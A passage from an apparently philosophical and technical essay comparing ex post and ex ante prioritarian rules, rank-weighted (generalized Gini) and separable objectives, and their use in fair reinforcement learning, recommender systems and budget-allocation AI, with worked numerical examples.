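However the first prospect turns out, its outcome is as good as having both people at 45. The second prospect gives both people 46, so it is better in every state, and the principle of State Dominance requires us to rank it higher. But Carlie and Dave each have an expected level of 50 under the first prospect. Under the principle of Ex Ante Pareto, a prospect is better if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody, so if we go by expected well-being, the first prospect should rank higher. The ex ante rule gives that ranking, although anyone who accepts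 the prioritarian ranking of outcomes already knows that the result will be worse. The other two rules rank the second prospect higher, even though it gives both people a lower expected level.

| Rule | Prospect Separability | State Dominance | Ex Ante Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ex ante | Yes | No | Yes |
| Expected equally distributed equivalent | No | Yes | Only if everyone has the same level in each state |

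Utilitarianism avoids the conflict. Ranking prospects by expected total well-being satisfies all three conditions, because it makes an outcome with people at 80 and 20 better than one with both at 46.

The charge against the ex post rule relies on the common but not obvious assumption that a prospect is better for someone whenever it gives her a higher expected level of well-being. Carlie might think that a chance of falling from 50 to 20 matters more than an equal chance of rising from 50 to 80. If the value of a prospect for her is its expected g(w), with the same g as in the moral rule, a certain 46 is better for her than the gamble. The ex post rule then satisfies Ex Ante Pareto as well as the other conditions.

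Prioritarians need a reason for the two curves to match, since caution about one's own life and priority for the worse off seem to be separate. John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, which derives a social sum from individuals' own evaluations of risk, provides one. Without the assumption about expected well-being, the theorem can support a prioritarian sum in which the two curves are the same. A critic could then say that g measures caution and has little to do with priority. If the curves differ, the table's entries for the ex post and ex ante rules do not change.

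### Dominance over states and people

The ex post rule looks like one option among several, but surprisingly weak premises lead to its general form. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, begin with a fixed population of at least three people and a finite number of equally likely states. They use two dominance conditions:

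- Social Statewise Dominance: if one prospect's outcome is at least as good in every state and better in some state, that prospect is better.
- Individual Stochastic Dominance: a prospect is better if it gives each person at least as high a chance of reaching every level, and gives somebody a higher chance of reaching some level.

The second condition is weaker than Ex Ante Pareto because it applies only when a person's chances improve in this clear-cut way. It does not assume that people should maximize their expected well-being. It includes Anteriority, the condition that two prospects are equally good if each person has the same chances of the same levels of well-being in both.

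The earlier example of Able, Baker and Rick shows how these conditions lead to separability. With rank weights of 3, 2 and 1, outcome y is better than x when Rick is at 70, and x is better than y when he is at 10. Now a fair coin determines the outcome, and we average the generalized Gini scores.

| Prospect | Heads | Tails | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | x, with Rick at 70 | y, with Rick at 10 | 309 |
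| Second | y, with Rick at 70 | y, with Rick at 10 | 310 |
| Third | y, with Rick at 70 | x, with Rick at 10 | 311 |

The second prospect beats the first by Social Statewise Dominance, since it is better on heads and the same on tails. The third beats the second for the same reason, with heads and tails reversed. So the third must be better than the first. But in both the first and the third, Able has an even chance of 50 or 54, Baker of 90 or 100, and Rick of 10 or 70. Anteriority therefore requires them to be equally good, which is a contradiction. Any failure of separability for known outcomes leads to a contradiction of this kind.

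Given continuity and the assumption that a change in one person's level can always make up for changes in everyone else's, separability gives a sum within each state. Gustafsson and colleagues extend the sum across states. To illustrate with plain addition, suppose a fair coin is tossed, and two people are at 3 and 5 on heads and at 2 and 4 on tails. We can replace heads with (8, 0) and tails with (0, 6) without changing how good either outcome is. Moving the second person's 6 from tails to heads leaves her chances the same, so the prospect is as good as (8, 6) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. Adding within heads gives (14, 0). We can reduce every prospect to a single total in this way and compare prospects by their totals.

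The resulting family of rules ranks prospects by the expected sum of a function of each person's level. Adding anonymity makes the function the same for everyone. The function can be concave, so these rules include ex post prioritarianism, despite the word "utilitarianism" in the paper's title. The family excludes the ex ante rule, which fails Social Statewise Dominance, and the third rule, which fails Individual Stochastic Dominance.

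A defender of rank weights must reject one of the two dominance conditions. If she applies the weights to expected levels, Anteriority holds, but Social Statewise Dominance fails. The first prospect then scores 319 and the second 318, although the second is never worse and is better on heads. It seems more natural to apply the weights within each state, as in the table, and reject Individual Stochastic Dominance. She can say that the third prospect is better than the first because Able's higher level comes when he is the worst off of the three. People's chances, taken separately, don't show how their levels compare in each state.

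That is a reasonable thing to say about Able, Baker and Rick, because nobody's chances are worse in the third prospect. In other cases, rejecting the condition means choosing worse chances for the only person affected. Suppose Ann is at 1 on heads and 100 on tails, whatever we do. Bob can be at 5 on heads and 12 on tails, or at 14 on heads and 5 on tails. The second option is clearly better for Bob, because it gives him an even chance of 5 or 14 instead of 5 or 12. But with rank weights of 2 and 1, the first option scores higher, by 65.5 to 63, because Bob's well-being counts double on tails and only once on heads. The expected equally distributed equivalent gives the same ranking, by 23.97 to 21.53. Ex post prioritarianism never favours worse chances for the only person affected, whatever the shape of g.

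Gustafsson and colleagues get a similar result when the population can vary, using a weaker condition that applies only to people who are sure to exist. In their example, Ann exists at level 1 on heads and doesn't exist on tails. Bob exists either way. In the first prospect he is at 1 on heads and 7 on tails, and in the second he is at 9 on heads and 1 on tails. Bob's chances are better in the second prospect and Ann is unaffected, so the second is better under the weaker condition.

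| Rule applied in each state | Average score of the first prospect | Average score of the second prospect |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Average utilitarianism | 4 | 3 |
| Ordinary Gini | 4 | 2 |
| Asheim and Zuber's rule, with β = ½ and c = 0 | 2.125 | 1.625 |

The weaker condition alone does not rule out preferring equal outcomes in Broome's coin case, because it applies only when states are rearranged in the same way for everyone who is sure to exist. Together with Social Statewise Dominance, anonymity, continuity and a minimal assumption about critical levels, it still implies that prospects are ranked by the expected score of a critical-level sum. These premises also imply existence independence, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them.

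A defender of rank weights has to reject the condition about people who are sure to exist. She might say that when Bob is at 9 and Ann is at 1, the inequality makes the outcome worse. But the first prospect reduces that inequality by worsening Bob's chances, without helping Ann. This resembles levelling down, except that the rule ranks the first prospect higher overall, which it can do while satisfying Pareto for known outcomes.

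### Near an upper limit

Some theories of risk also make remote people matter, including theories that rank known outcomes separably. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas 2023) starts with a dying person who can have one more year of happy life. The devil offers her ten years with a probability of 0.999 instead, then a hundred years with a slightly lower probability, and so on. Each trade seems worth making. After 50,000 trades, her chance of surviving the night is less than one in 10²¹.

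We must reject some step in this sequence, accept its conclusion, or deny that "better than" is transitive. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if it implies that sometimes no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a slight drop in its probability. They call a theory reckless if it implies that, for any certain good, a tiny chance of a large enough prize is better.

One way to be timid is to put an upper limit on utility. Suppose that more good lives are always better, but the utility of the total number approaches 1 without reaching it, and a million lives have a utility of 0.9999. A remote galaxy has an even chance of containing a million good lives, whatever we do. We can either create a million lives here in a state of probability 0.0001 where the galaxy is empty, or create as many lives as we like in every state where the galaxy is full.

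The first option has a 0.5001 probability of leading to a million lives, so its expected utility is about 0.50005. The second option's expected utility cannot exceed 0.5, even if it creates a trillion lives, because the remote lives have already brought utility close to its limit. So the first option is better, although the second is 5,000 times as likely to create lives and would create far more of them. If the galaxy were certain to be empty, the second would be much better.

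The theory ranks known outcomes by the number of lives, so unaffected lives cannot change that ranking. When outcomes are uncertain, unaffected lives can matter because we apply a curve to the total before averaging, as in the case of Ann and Cecil. Beckstead and Thomas allow that modest failures of separability might be acceptable, but object to failures this large. They also doubt that a lot of good things happening long ago in other galaxies could make it only trivially valuable to lift hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty.

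### Not knowing how the Egyptians lived

Remote people can also matter because we are uncertain about them. Wilkinson shows this with a choice between a modest good for certain and a small chance of a much larger one. Suppose the safe option adds 1 unit of value to the world and the risky option has a 1% chance of adding 1,000.

A cautious chooser could prefer the safe option. If she weights probabilities with I(p) = p², the risk counterpart of the ordinary Gini, the risky option scores 0.01² × 1,000 = 0.1, less than the safe option's 1. Adding any known amount of value in ancient Egypt raises both scores equally, so her preference stays the same.

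Now suppose she does not know how much value there was in ancient Egypt. Her probabilities peak at some figure and fall off exponentially on either side (a Laplace distribution), and the true figure is on average 1,000 units from the peak. The true figure is independent of the result of either option.

For any target for the total value of the world, the safe option makes the difference between missing and reaching it only if Egypt leaves the world short by no more than 1 unit. The risky option makes the difference if Egypt leaves the world short by no more than 1,000 units and the 1% chance comes up. The second range is so much wider that the risky option is at least six times as likely to make the difference. It therefore gives a better chance of reaching any given total, so any theory that respects stochastic dominance, including the cautious chooser's own, has to rank it higher.

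Research in Egyptology could now change her decision even though she can do nothing for the Egyptians. If an excavation settled how well they lived, she would go back to the safe option, whatever the answer turned out to be. So she chooses the risky option while knowing that she would choose the safe one if she learned more. In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson counts this conflict with the rankings we would make with more information among the problems that often come with refusing to pursue tiny chances of enormous value.

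We could avoid the reversal by requiring that adding an independent, unaffected prospect to both options never changes their ranking. Wilkinson calls this Separability for Independent Options. Together with stochastic dominance, it implies almost all the verdicts of expected value theory, so it permits hardly any caution about value itself. It also implies what he calls fanaticism, which is nearly the same as recklessness.

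The word "independent" is needed for consistency. A St Petersburg game pays 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛, and so on without end. Compare playing it only if a coin lands heads with playing it only if the coin lands tails. The two options are equally good because they offer the same chances of the same prizes. Now suppose that, whichever we choose, a remote person receives the game's payout if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If we play on heads, there is a ½ chance of a total of 0, a ¼ chance of 4, a ⅛ chance of 8, and so on. If we play on tails, the chances are the same except that the 0 becomes a 2. Playing on tails is therefore better by stochastic dominance, so adding the same prospect to two equally good options has made one better than the other. Jeffrey Russell used this case to show that fanaticism, stochastic dominance and unrestricted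 separability for prospects cannot all be true.

Russell also considers limiting separability to unaffected prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. Wilkinson objects that our choices could then still depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played a St Petersburg game. His own restriction avoids this whenever her game is independent of our choice. His simplest defence is that we should follow the Egyptology intuition as far as stochastic dominance and transitivity allow. This is sensible, but anyone who finds fanaticism less believable than our choices depending slightly on ancient Egypt can reject separability under uncertainty instead of accepting fanaticism.

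Giving priority to the worse off does not remove the difficulty. If g(w) = −1/w and all levels are above zero, a gain to one person can add only a limited amount to the total. With a fixed population, the total has an upper limit too, and the terms for unaffected people still cancel, because the limit applies to each person separately. But if the population can grow, each extra life well above the critical level adds about as much as the last, so the sum has no limit. An ex post prioritarian would then give up any certain benefit to the people alive today for a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating enough good lives.

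## Rank-dependent and separable objectives in machine learning

Developers of learning systems also have to rank uncertain options, often on behalf of several users. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Its policy is how it chooses actions, and its return is the total reward it collects, usually with later rewards discounted. With several users, developers usually maximize the sum of the users' returns, which can be high even if one user does badly. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) replaced the sum with a generalized Gini in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning with Average and Discounted Rewards*. They applied it to returns instead of well-being levels, and the "users" can be roads or animal species.

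### From a list of returns to a training signal

Suppose three users have expected returns of 12, 5 and 9 under the current policy. Training then goes as follows:

1. Sort the returns from lowest to highest: 5, 9, 12.
2. Apply falling weights. Siddique and colleagues halve the weight at each position, so with three users the weights are in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, and the score is 4×5 + 2×9 + 12 = 50.
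3. For each user, estimate how her return would respond to a small change in the policy.
4. Multiply each response by that user's weight, add up the results, and change the policy in the direction that raises the score fastest. This direction is the gradient.

Suppose a small change to the policy would raise the first user's return by 3 units for every unit the second user loses, and would not affect the third. The sum of the returns would rise by 2, but the Gini score would change by 3×1 − 1×4 = −1, so training would push the policy the other way. If the third user's return were 4 instead of 9, the second user would be in the middle, with a weight of 2. The score would then rise by 1 and training would make the change, so the direction of training can depend on the return of a user whom the change does not affect.

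With halving weights, or any other geometric weights, this happens only when the unaffected user's return moves into or out of the gap between the two affected users' returns. In the largest of the 2020 experiments, with 16 users, the lowest return has 32,768 times the weight of the highest and about half of the total weight.

The score is piecewise linear because the weights change only when the users' ranking changes. With three users, it has six linear pieces, one for each ranking, and kinks where users tie. In the game that Cousins describes, the adversary assigns the weights in whichever of the six orders gives the lowest total, and that total is the Gini score. The score is therefore the minimum of six linear functions, which makes it concave.

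A concave objective makes the best policy easier to find. If policies may randomize, the achievable lists of expected returns form a convex set, so a list that no small change can improve is the best one available. This doesn't hold for the parameters of a neural network, so training can still get stuck short of the best policy.

### Averaging before or after weighting

Siddique and colleagues apply the weights to expected returns, which are averages over many possible runs. One could instead apply the weights to the returns in each run and then average the resulting scores.

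Suppose a policy gives 10 units to one of two users, chosen by a fair coin, and the welfare function puts a weight of 2/3 on the worse-off user and 1/3 on the better-off user. Each user's expected return is 5, so the welfare of the expected returns is 5. But every run ends with one user at 0 and the other at 10, so the expected welfare is 3.33. By Jensen's inequality, expected welfare can never exceed the welfare of the expected returns when the welfare function is concave.

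This is again the choice between ex ante and ex post rules. The ex ante rule treats the coin toss as perfectly equal, so a policy that randomizes can score higher than any policy that doesn't. The averages describe how the two users fare if they both deal with the system every day, since each will get about 5 units a day, but if the system runs only once, one of them gets nothing.

Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* that developers have to maximize the welfare of expected returns to guarantee fair treatment, because the welfare function is non-linear. Non-linearity explains why this objective differs from expected welfare, but it doesn't show which of the two is fair. For a system that runs once, only expected welfare accounts for inequality in the actual outcome.

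The choice of algorithm can also unintentionally determine whether the weights are applied before or after averaging over possible outcomes. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, can follow the steps above. The 2020 paper also adapts the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns how much return to expect from each action. The adapted version selects actions by applying the weights after each observed change of state, before averaging. It therefore maximizes expected welfare, which is a lower bound on the intended objective.

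Returns also build up over time, which complicates rank-dependent weighting. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system that has given 10 units to one user and none to the other. It can now give them 0 and 10 respectively, or 5 each. With weights of 0.8 for the worse-off user and 0.2 for the better-off user, the equal split scores higher, by 5 to 2, if we count only future returns. If we include past returns, giving 10 to the second user scores higher, by 10 to 7, because both users then have 10 in total.

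The square-root rule reverses its ranking in the same way, so this dependence on the past does not come from rank weights. It arises because the past returns belong to the people whom the choice affects. Siddique, Li and Cao conclude that a system should keep track of what each user has already received. Tracking this helps if the system cannot randomize or if we judge each run separately. But for the welfare of expected returns, the 2020 paper proves that a randomizing policy with no memory can always reach the highest possible score.

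### Power means

The separable objectives in this field are mostly power means. For n users with equal weights, the power mean of their levels is

M = [(w₁^p + w₂^p + … + wₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

With p = 1 the power mean is the ordinary average. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest level as p falls without limit. Any p below 1 favours the worse off and gives the same ranking as the Atkinson form with γ = 1 − p. With p = ½, (4, 36) has a power mean of 16, the level we found earlier would be equally good if both people had it. Cousins also allows unequal weights, but these belong to particular groups and do not change with rank.

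Cousins derives the family from axioms that go back to Debreu and Gorman. Separability and its companion axioms give a sum of g(w), indifference to the unit makes g a power or a logarithm, and Pigou-Dalton requires p to be below 1. These conditions fix the ranking but not the scores, so Cousins adds multiplicative linearity (doubling every level doubles the score) and unit scale (the score is 1 when everyone is at 1). Together, these two axioms produce the root of the average in the formula.

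According to Cousins, a slightly different set of axioms yields the Gini class. The derivation and Ebert's axioms differ in two ways. Rank-separability replaces separability, and adding the same number to every level must also leave the ranking unchanged.

The families differ in the same way during training. Under a power mean, the ratio between two users' weights depends only on their own levels. With p = ½ and returns of 12 and 5, a unit for the second user counts about 1.55 times as much as a unit for the first. Training therefore accepts a change that gives the first user 3 units for each unit the second loses. With p below about −0.25, it rejects that change. The third user's return doesn't matter in either case.

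Power means cannot handle negative levels, which are common in reinforcement learning. In one of the 2020 experiments, rewards are waiting times with a minus sign. The generalized Gini works on these rewards directly. To use a power mean, a developer could drop the minus sign and minimize a mean of the waiting times with p above 1, which Cousins calls a malfare function.

### Experiments on control problems

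Siddique and colleagues tested their method on three simulated problems. In one, a system manages sea otters and the abalone they eat, through actions such as introducing otters or preventing poaching. Each species' return is its population density. In another, a system controls the traffic lights where four roads meet. In the third, it divides bandwidth among 16 computers in a data centre. The researchers adapted DQN and two policy-gradient algorithms, A2C and PPO, to the generalized Gini and compared the adapted versions with the ordinary ones, though they left DQN out of the data-centre test.

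In the species problem, all three adapted algorithms had higher generalized Gini scores than the originals when results were averaged over 50 training runs. They also had a higher minimum density and less variation between the species, but a lower total density. This shows that the training works, since each algorithm did better on the objective it was given, but it doesn't show whether the generalized Gini was the right objective.

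Siddique and colleagues (2026) train a single network to cover many sets of weights, so that a user can choose among policies afterwards. Their first method, F-MDQ, replaces the weighted sum of returns in an existing algorithm, Envelope, with Gini scores. FN-MDQ adds a memory of past rewards, and FNS-MDQ also randomizes. They compare these methods with Envelope and two other baselines, PCN and GPI-LS. PCN learns to produce whatever returns a user requests, and GPI-LS combines policies it has already learned.

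The tasks were the species problem, gathering three kinds of resource on a grid, and advertising seven products. The new methods had the highest Gini scores in all three. The researchers also measured hypervolume, the size of the region of return lists that a method's policies cover, to check whether the methods still offered a good range of options while aiming for fairness. The table gives averages over five runs, with the reported spread.

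| Method | Species (×10⁴) | Resources (×10⁵) | Advertising (×10⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCN | 1.81 ± 0.14 | 11.69 ± 0.90 | 10.17 ± 0.22 |
| GPI-LS | 2.82 ± 0.03 | 7.33 ± 0.19 | 10.44 ± 0.86 |
| Envelope | 2.35 ± 0.18 | 17.51 ± 3.73 | 10.55 ± 1.96 |
| F-MDQ | 2.22 ± 0.19 | 16.92 ± 1.63 | 10.45 ± 2.40 |
| FN-MDQ | 2.34 ± 0.07 | 20.38 ± 1.49 | 10.51 ± 2.42 |
| FNS-MDQ | 2.91 ± 0.20 | 24.40 ± 2.22 | 10.62 ± 2.45 |

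F-MDQ does slightly worse than Envelope on every task. FNS-MDQ has the highest average each time, but its lead is clear only for resources. None of the baselines maximizes a prioritarian sum, so the experiment doesn't compare the two families.

In their paper on inference-time alignment, Siddique and colleagues propose a method for developers who have already trained a policy on total reward and don't want to retrain it. They leave that policy unchanged and train a second, smaller network to estimate how each action would affect the Gini score, given what every user has received so far. When the system runs, it multiplies each action's original probability by a factor based on this estimate, then rescales the results so they sum to one. For example, if the policy would choose two actions with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the factors are 1 and 3, the new probabilities are one third and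 two thirds. The system must observe each user's reward separately. The researchers report much better welfare scores with a competitive total return.

### Recommendations

*Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings* (Do and Usunier, 2022) compared the two families in an experiment on recommender systems. It considered both users and the items that compete for their attention. A user's level is the quality of her recommendations, and an item's level is how much exposure it gets. The paper's objective is a weighted average of one generalized Gini for users and another for items.

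The experiments used data on about 2,000 listeners and 2,500 artists from the music service Last.fm, and on 15,000 users and 15,000 films from MovieLens. One task was to balance total user satisfaction against equal exposure for items, and another was to balance the satisfaction of the worst-off 25% or 50% of users against equal exposure. On both tasks, the Gini objective achieved better trade-offs than one of the baselines, a separable objective that adds up powers or logarithms of the levels.

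However, Do and Usunier measured inequality of exposure by the Gini index and satisfaction by the total for the worst-off users. A generalized Gini can target exactly these quantities, and they say they expected it to perform best for this reason. If they had scored the results by a sum of logarithms, the separable objective would have had the same advantage.

The Gini objective also took more computation. The standard version of the researchers' optimization method doesn't work on a function with kinks, so they smoothed the objective and gradually reduced the smoothing. They ran 5,000 steps on Last.fm and 50,000 on MovieLens, compared with 1,000 and 5,000 for the separable objective. In theory, cutting the guaranteed maximum error to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many steps with this method, and ten times as many with an objective that is already smooth.

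### Choosing whom to treat

Economists use rank weights for a related learning problem, in which a government uses an experiment to decide who should get a treatment such as job training. In *Equality-Minded Treatment Choice* (2021), Toru Kitagawa and Aleksey Tetenov consider rules that assign treatment by characteristics such as education and past earnings. They use the experimental data to estimate the whole distribution of incomes each rule would produce, then weight incomes by rank and choose the rule with the highest score. If the experimenters know each participant's chance of treatment, the expected shortfall from the best available rule shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

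A government that maximizes average income, or any sum of g(w), can decide about each group separately, as long as it is free to treat any combination of groups. With rank weights, the right decision for one group can depend on incomes in the others. Suppose training would raise the incomes of the poorer half of one group by 4 units each and lower those of the richer half by 8 units each, and an equally large group gets no training. As with the remote population in the earlier example, training is better than no training under the ordinary Gini if the untrained people all have incomes between those of the two halves, and worse if they are all richer than both.

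### An independence axiom about ratios

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the generalized Gini violates a condition they call independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality. The name suggests separability, but the condition is about ratios. Take two policies in one problem and two policies in another, where the users may have different rewards. Write Vᵢ(1) and Vᵢ(2) for user i's expected returns under the first pair, and V′ᵢ(1) and V′ᵢ(2) for her returns under the second pair. The axiom applies when

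Vᵢ(1) / Vᵢ(2) = V′ᵢ(1) / V′ᵢ(2) for every user i.

In that case, policy 1 must be at least as good as policy 2 in both problems or in neither.

This axiom implies separability when all returns are positive. An unaffected user has a ratio of 1 whatever her level, so changing her level cannot change the ranking. But the axiom also requires the ranking to stay the same if we multiply one user's returns by any positive number and leave everyone else's unchanged, which separability does not require.

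Mandal and Gan's proof relies on this second requirement. In their example, each run has eight steps. The first policy gives two users rewards of 4 and 4, and the second gives them 6 and 3. They then multiply the second user's rewards by four.

| Rule | (4, 4) | (6, 3) | (4, 16) | (6, 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized Gini, weights 3 and 1 | 16 | 15 | 28 | 30 |
| Utilitarianism | 8 | 9 | 20 | 18 |
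| Prioritarianism, g(w) = √w | 4.00 | 4.18 | 6.00 | 5.91 |
| Product of returns | 16 | 18 | 64 | 72 |

The generalized Gini reverses its ranking, but so do utilitarianism and the square-root rule, which are both separable. The example also has too few people to show that the generalized Gini fails separability, since that takes at least three.

The proof also has a gap. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the two policies tie in both problems. Mandal and Gan give a separate example for this case, but it also fails, because the second policy scores higher both times. The result is still correct. With those weights, (2, 2) is better than (1, 3), but (1, 30) is better than (2, 20).

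Only the product of users' returns, known as Nash welfare, satisfies the ratio axiom together with Pareto, anonymity and continuity. It ranks outcomes by the sum of the logarithms of the returns, so it gives the same ranking as the power mean with p = 0. The ratio axiom is attractive if we can't compare one user's reward units with another's. The generalized Gini requires that comparison because it sorts users by their returns. Once we assume that levels are comparable, multiplying one user's returns by four makes her better off relative to the others, and we have no reason to expect the ranking of outcomes to stay the same.

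Mandal and Gan also find that Nash welfare is harder to learn. Their upper bound on the shortfall grows exponentially with the number of users, partly because a product of many returns can be very large. Their bound for the generalized Gini does not depend on the number of users.

### Why researchers choose rank weights

Siddique and colleagues require a fair objective to satisfy efficiency, impartiality and equity, which correspond to Pareto, anonymity and Pigou-Dalton. They choose the generalized Gini because it has all three properties, is simple, has well-understood axioms thanks to Weymark, and includes utilitarianism, maximin and leximin as special or limiting cases. None of these reasons concerns unaffected users. The sum of square roots has the same three properties for positive returns and is just as simple, so the argument gives no reason to prefer rank weights to a separable rule.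 The 2026 paper on inference-time alignment calls the generalized Gini a canonical choice and notes that its method would work with any concave welfare function that has the three properties.

Do and Usunier object to additive separability because it limits the solutions a developer can reach. They consider a solution fair if no alternative improves the Lorenz curve for users or items without worsening the curve for the other side. Every such solution maximizes some generalized Gini objective, but their separable baseline cannot reach all of those solutions.

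That is a limit of the baseline, which has only one adjustable power for users and one for items. A separable objective can reach all of these solutions if g can be chosen freely. For any solution that a generalized Gini selects, we can choose g so that its slope at each person's level equals that person's rank weight, with a kink where people tie. The weights fall as levels rise, so g is concave. Both objectives then trade small gains and losses at the same rates around that solution. Since both are concave and the set of possible levels is convex, the solution is best under both.

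But we would need to know the solution before we could choose g this way. Rank weights are easier to set in advance, because a developer can decide to favour the worst-off quarter of users without knowing how badly off they will be. This is a good practical reason to use them, but it is irrelevant to whether one user's return should affect a trade-off between two others. Developers settle that question when they choose the objective, even if they haven't considered it.

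## What a limited scope requires of an AI objective

Any such objective needs a reference population, the people whose levels enter the calculation. Developers seldom have data on everyone, so they will usually limit the objective's scope to a group such as the customers of one service or the residents of one area. Leaving people out can be harmless under a separable rule, but it can change what the system does under a rank-dependent rule.

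The harmless case follows from Prospect Separability, which lets a decision-maker leave out everyone who is sure to be unaffected and still reach the same verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the tractability argument and assumes that all human beings count, so the argument shows how to reach the right verdict for everyone by looking at only a few of them. This saves a human decision-maker some effort, and it may help an AI system more, because the system may have no information about anyone it does not serve.

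Separability for known outcomes is necessary for an objective to ignore unaffected users, but it is not sufficient. Suppose a developer computes the power mean of the users' returns in each run and averages the results over runs. The power mean is the equally distributed equivalent, so this is the rule under which Cecil's level changed which option was better for Ann. If the developer instead adds up the powers of the returns in each run, without taking the final root, and averages those sums over runs, the unaffected users cancel out.

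### Two plans for one district

Suppose an AI system that allocates a district's budget is choosing between two plans. Plan P raises A from 20 to 26, and plan Q raises B from 60 to 73. Neither plan affects anyone else. The table shows how much each plan adds to the ordinary Gini score, before dividing by a common number, for different registers of who counts.

| Register | Weights of A and B | Plan P adds | Plan Q adds | Better plan |
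|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 and 1 | 18 | 13 | P |
| A, B and one person at 100 | 5 and 3 | 30 | 39 | Q |
| A, B and two people at 100 | 7 and 5 | 42 | 65 | Q |
| A, B, two people at 100 and two at 40 | 11 and 5 | 66 | 65 | P |

A sum of logarithms ranks plan P higher whoever else is on the register, because plan P adds 0.262 to the sum and plan Q adds 0.196. Plain addition always ranks plan Q higher, by 13 to 6. So separability doesn't determine which plan is better, but under a separable rule the answer cannot depend on how many bystanders the developer included.

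On Buchak's view, each ranking the Gini produces is right for the set of people it covers, so somebody has to choose that set before the system runs.

### Who keeps the register

Choosing the register is therefore a policy decision under a rank-dependent objective, even if it looks technical. Including everyone in the district may lead to the opposite plan from including only people who have used the service. The people whose inclusion changes the plan have no stake in the outcome, so we can't expect them to notice or complain.

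This also makes the register easy to manipulate without falsifying a record or misreporting anyone's well-being. Someone who wants plan Q only has to enrol one person at 100. An opponent who finds two people at 100 on the register can switch the choice back to plan P by enrolling two people at 40.

A separable objective removes this kind of manipulation but not every kind. If B has two accounts and the system counts each as a separate person, plan Q adds 0.392 to the sum of logarithms and beats plan P. Leaving A off the register would also make the system choose Q. The operator still has to list each affected person exactly once, but including unaffected people no longer changes the choice.

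A rank-dependent objective also needs up-to-date information about people whom its plans don't affect. Suppose the register contains A, B and one person at 100, so that the system favours plan Q. If that person falls ill and drops to 40, the weights of A and B become 5 and 1, and plan P wins by 30 to 13. The operator only needs to know whether that person's level is above, below or between those of A and B. But different choices involve different people, so in practice the operator would have to monitor everybody. That is expensive and means collecting personal data on people whom most of the system's decisions don't concern.

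### When every district improves and the country does worse

A developer might avoid a national register by running a separate copy of the system in each district. Economists studied a similar problem in measuring poverty. Shorrocks and Foster (1991), in *Subgroup Consistent Poverty Indices*, call an index subgroup consistent if overall poverty falls whenever poverty falls within one group and stays the same outside it. They point out that many indices economists had recently proposed fail this test. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank book, describes an analyst who finds that poverty has fallen in each of a country's two regions but risen nationally, a conflict that may come entirely from how the analyst measures poverty.

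Measures of how well off a population is can fail in the same way. A policy could raise the average income of the poorest 20 percent in every region and still lower it for the poorest 20 percent of the whole country. According to *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, the median and the Sen mean have the same defect. A presentation by the Oxford research centre OPHI gives Amartya Sen's welfare index the same formula as the ordinary Gini score. General means, the family that includes the power means, all avoid this defect.

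To see how the failure happens, suppose the two people at 100 live in a district of their own and the country switches from plan Q to plan P.

| Ordinary Gini score | Plan Q | Plan P |
|---|---|---|
| District of A and B | 33.25 | 34.5 |
| District of the two people at 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Whole country | 56.6 | 55.1 |

One district's score rises and the other's stays the same, but the national score falls. If the two people at 100 also gained one unit each, both districts' scores would rise and the national score would still fall, to 55.4.

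So separate copies of a system, each with a rank-dependent objective, can work against the same objective applied to the whole country. The copy in A and B's district chooses plan P, as its objective requires. Every copy does its own job correctly, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the problem. If the objective is instead a sum of g(w), the national score is the sum of the district scores. The copies together then do as well as a single national system could, provided no copy's choices affect another district.

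Subgroup consistency is a weaker requirement than an exact breakdown of inequality into parts. Some indices split total inequality into inequality within groups and inequality between them. The Atkinson measures don't, but *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* reports that they are still subgroup consistent, while the Gini coefficient is not. This difference has influenced official statistics. *IHDI* (2011), a paper on the inequality-adjusted Human Development Index, explains that the index's design lets analysts break national figures down by region or ethnic group, and that the Gini coefficient doesn't let them do this accurately.

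Another way to restore consistency is to build the districts into the rule. Fleurbaey, Moramarco and Peragine (2024), in *Measuring inequality and welfare when some inequalities matter more than others*, first score each group with a function that penalizes inequality within it, then combine the group scores with a function that penalizes inequality more strongly. They designed the rule for incomes, with groups such as races or people of similar family background, because they think inequality between such groups is worse than inequality within them. The total always rises when one group's score rises and the others stay the same.

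However, in the version of their rule that combines power means, unaffected members of a group can still matter. Suppose we score each district by its average and add up −1/average over the districts. A now shares a district with one unaffected neighbour, and B shares another with an unaffected person at 60. Plan P is better if A's neighbour is at 20, and plan Q is better if she is at 180. An unaffected person in a third district can't change the choice. The ranking therefore depends on unaffected neighbours but not on unaffected strangers, which is roughly what relational egalitarians want. But the rule shares a weakness with Grill's birth cohorts, because moving a person from one group to another can change the score even if everyone's level stays the same.

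### Users who have left

Scope has limits in time too. Siddique and colleagues (2020) train systems for a fixed set of users, so nobody joins or leaves. Even so, they find that the best policy can depend on where the system starts. In one example with three states, the best policy from the first state takes an action in the second that would not be best if the evaluation began there. A system that re-evaluates from each new state therefore has an incentive to abandon its own plan. It also can't rely on dynamic programming, which assumes that the remainder of a best plan is itself a best plan. This problem arises with discounted rewards. With average reward over an unlimited future, the preferences no longer depend on the starting state, provided that the system can always get back to the states that matter.

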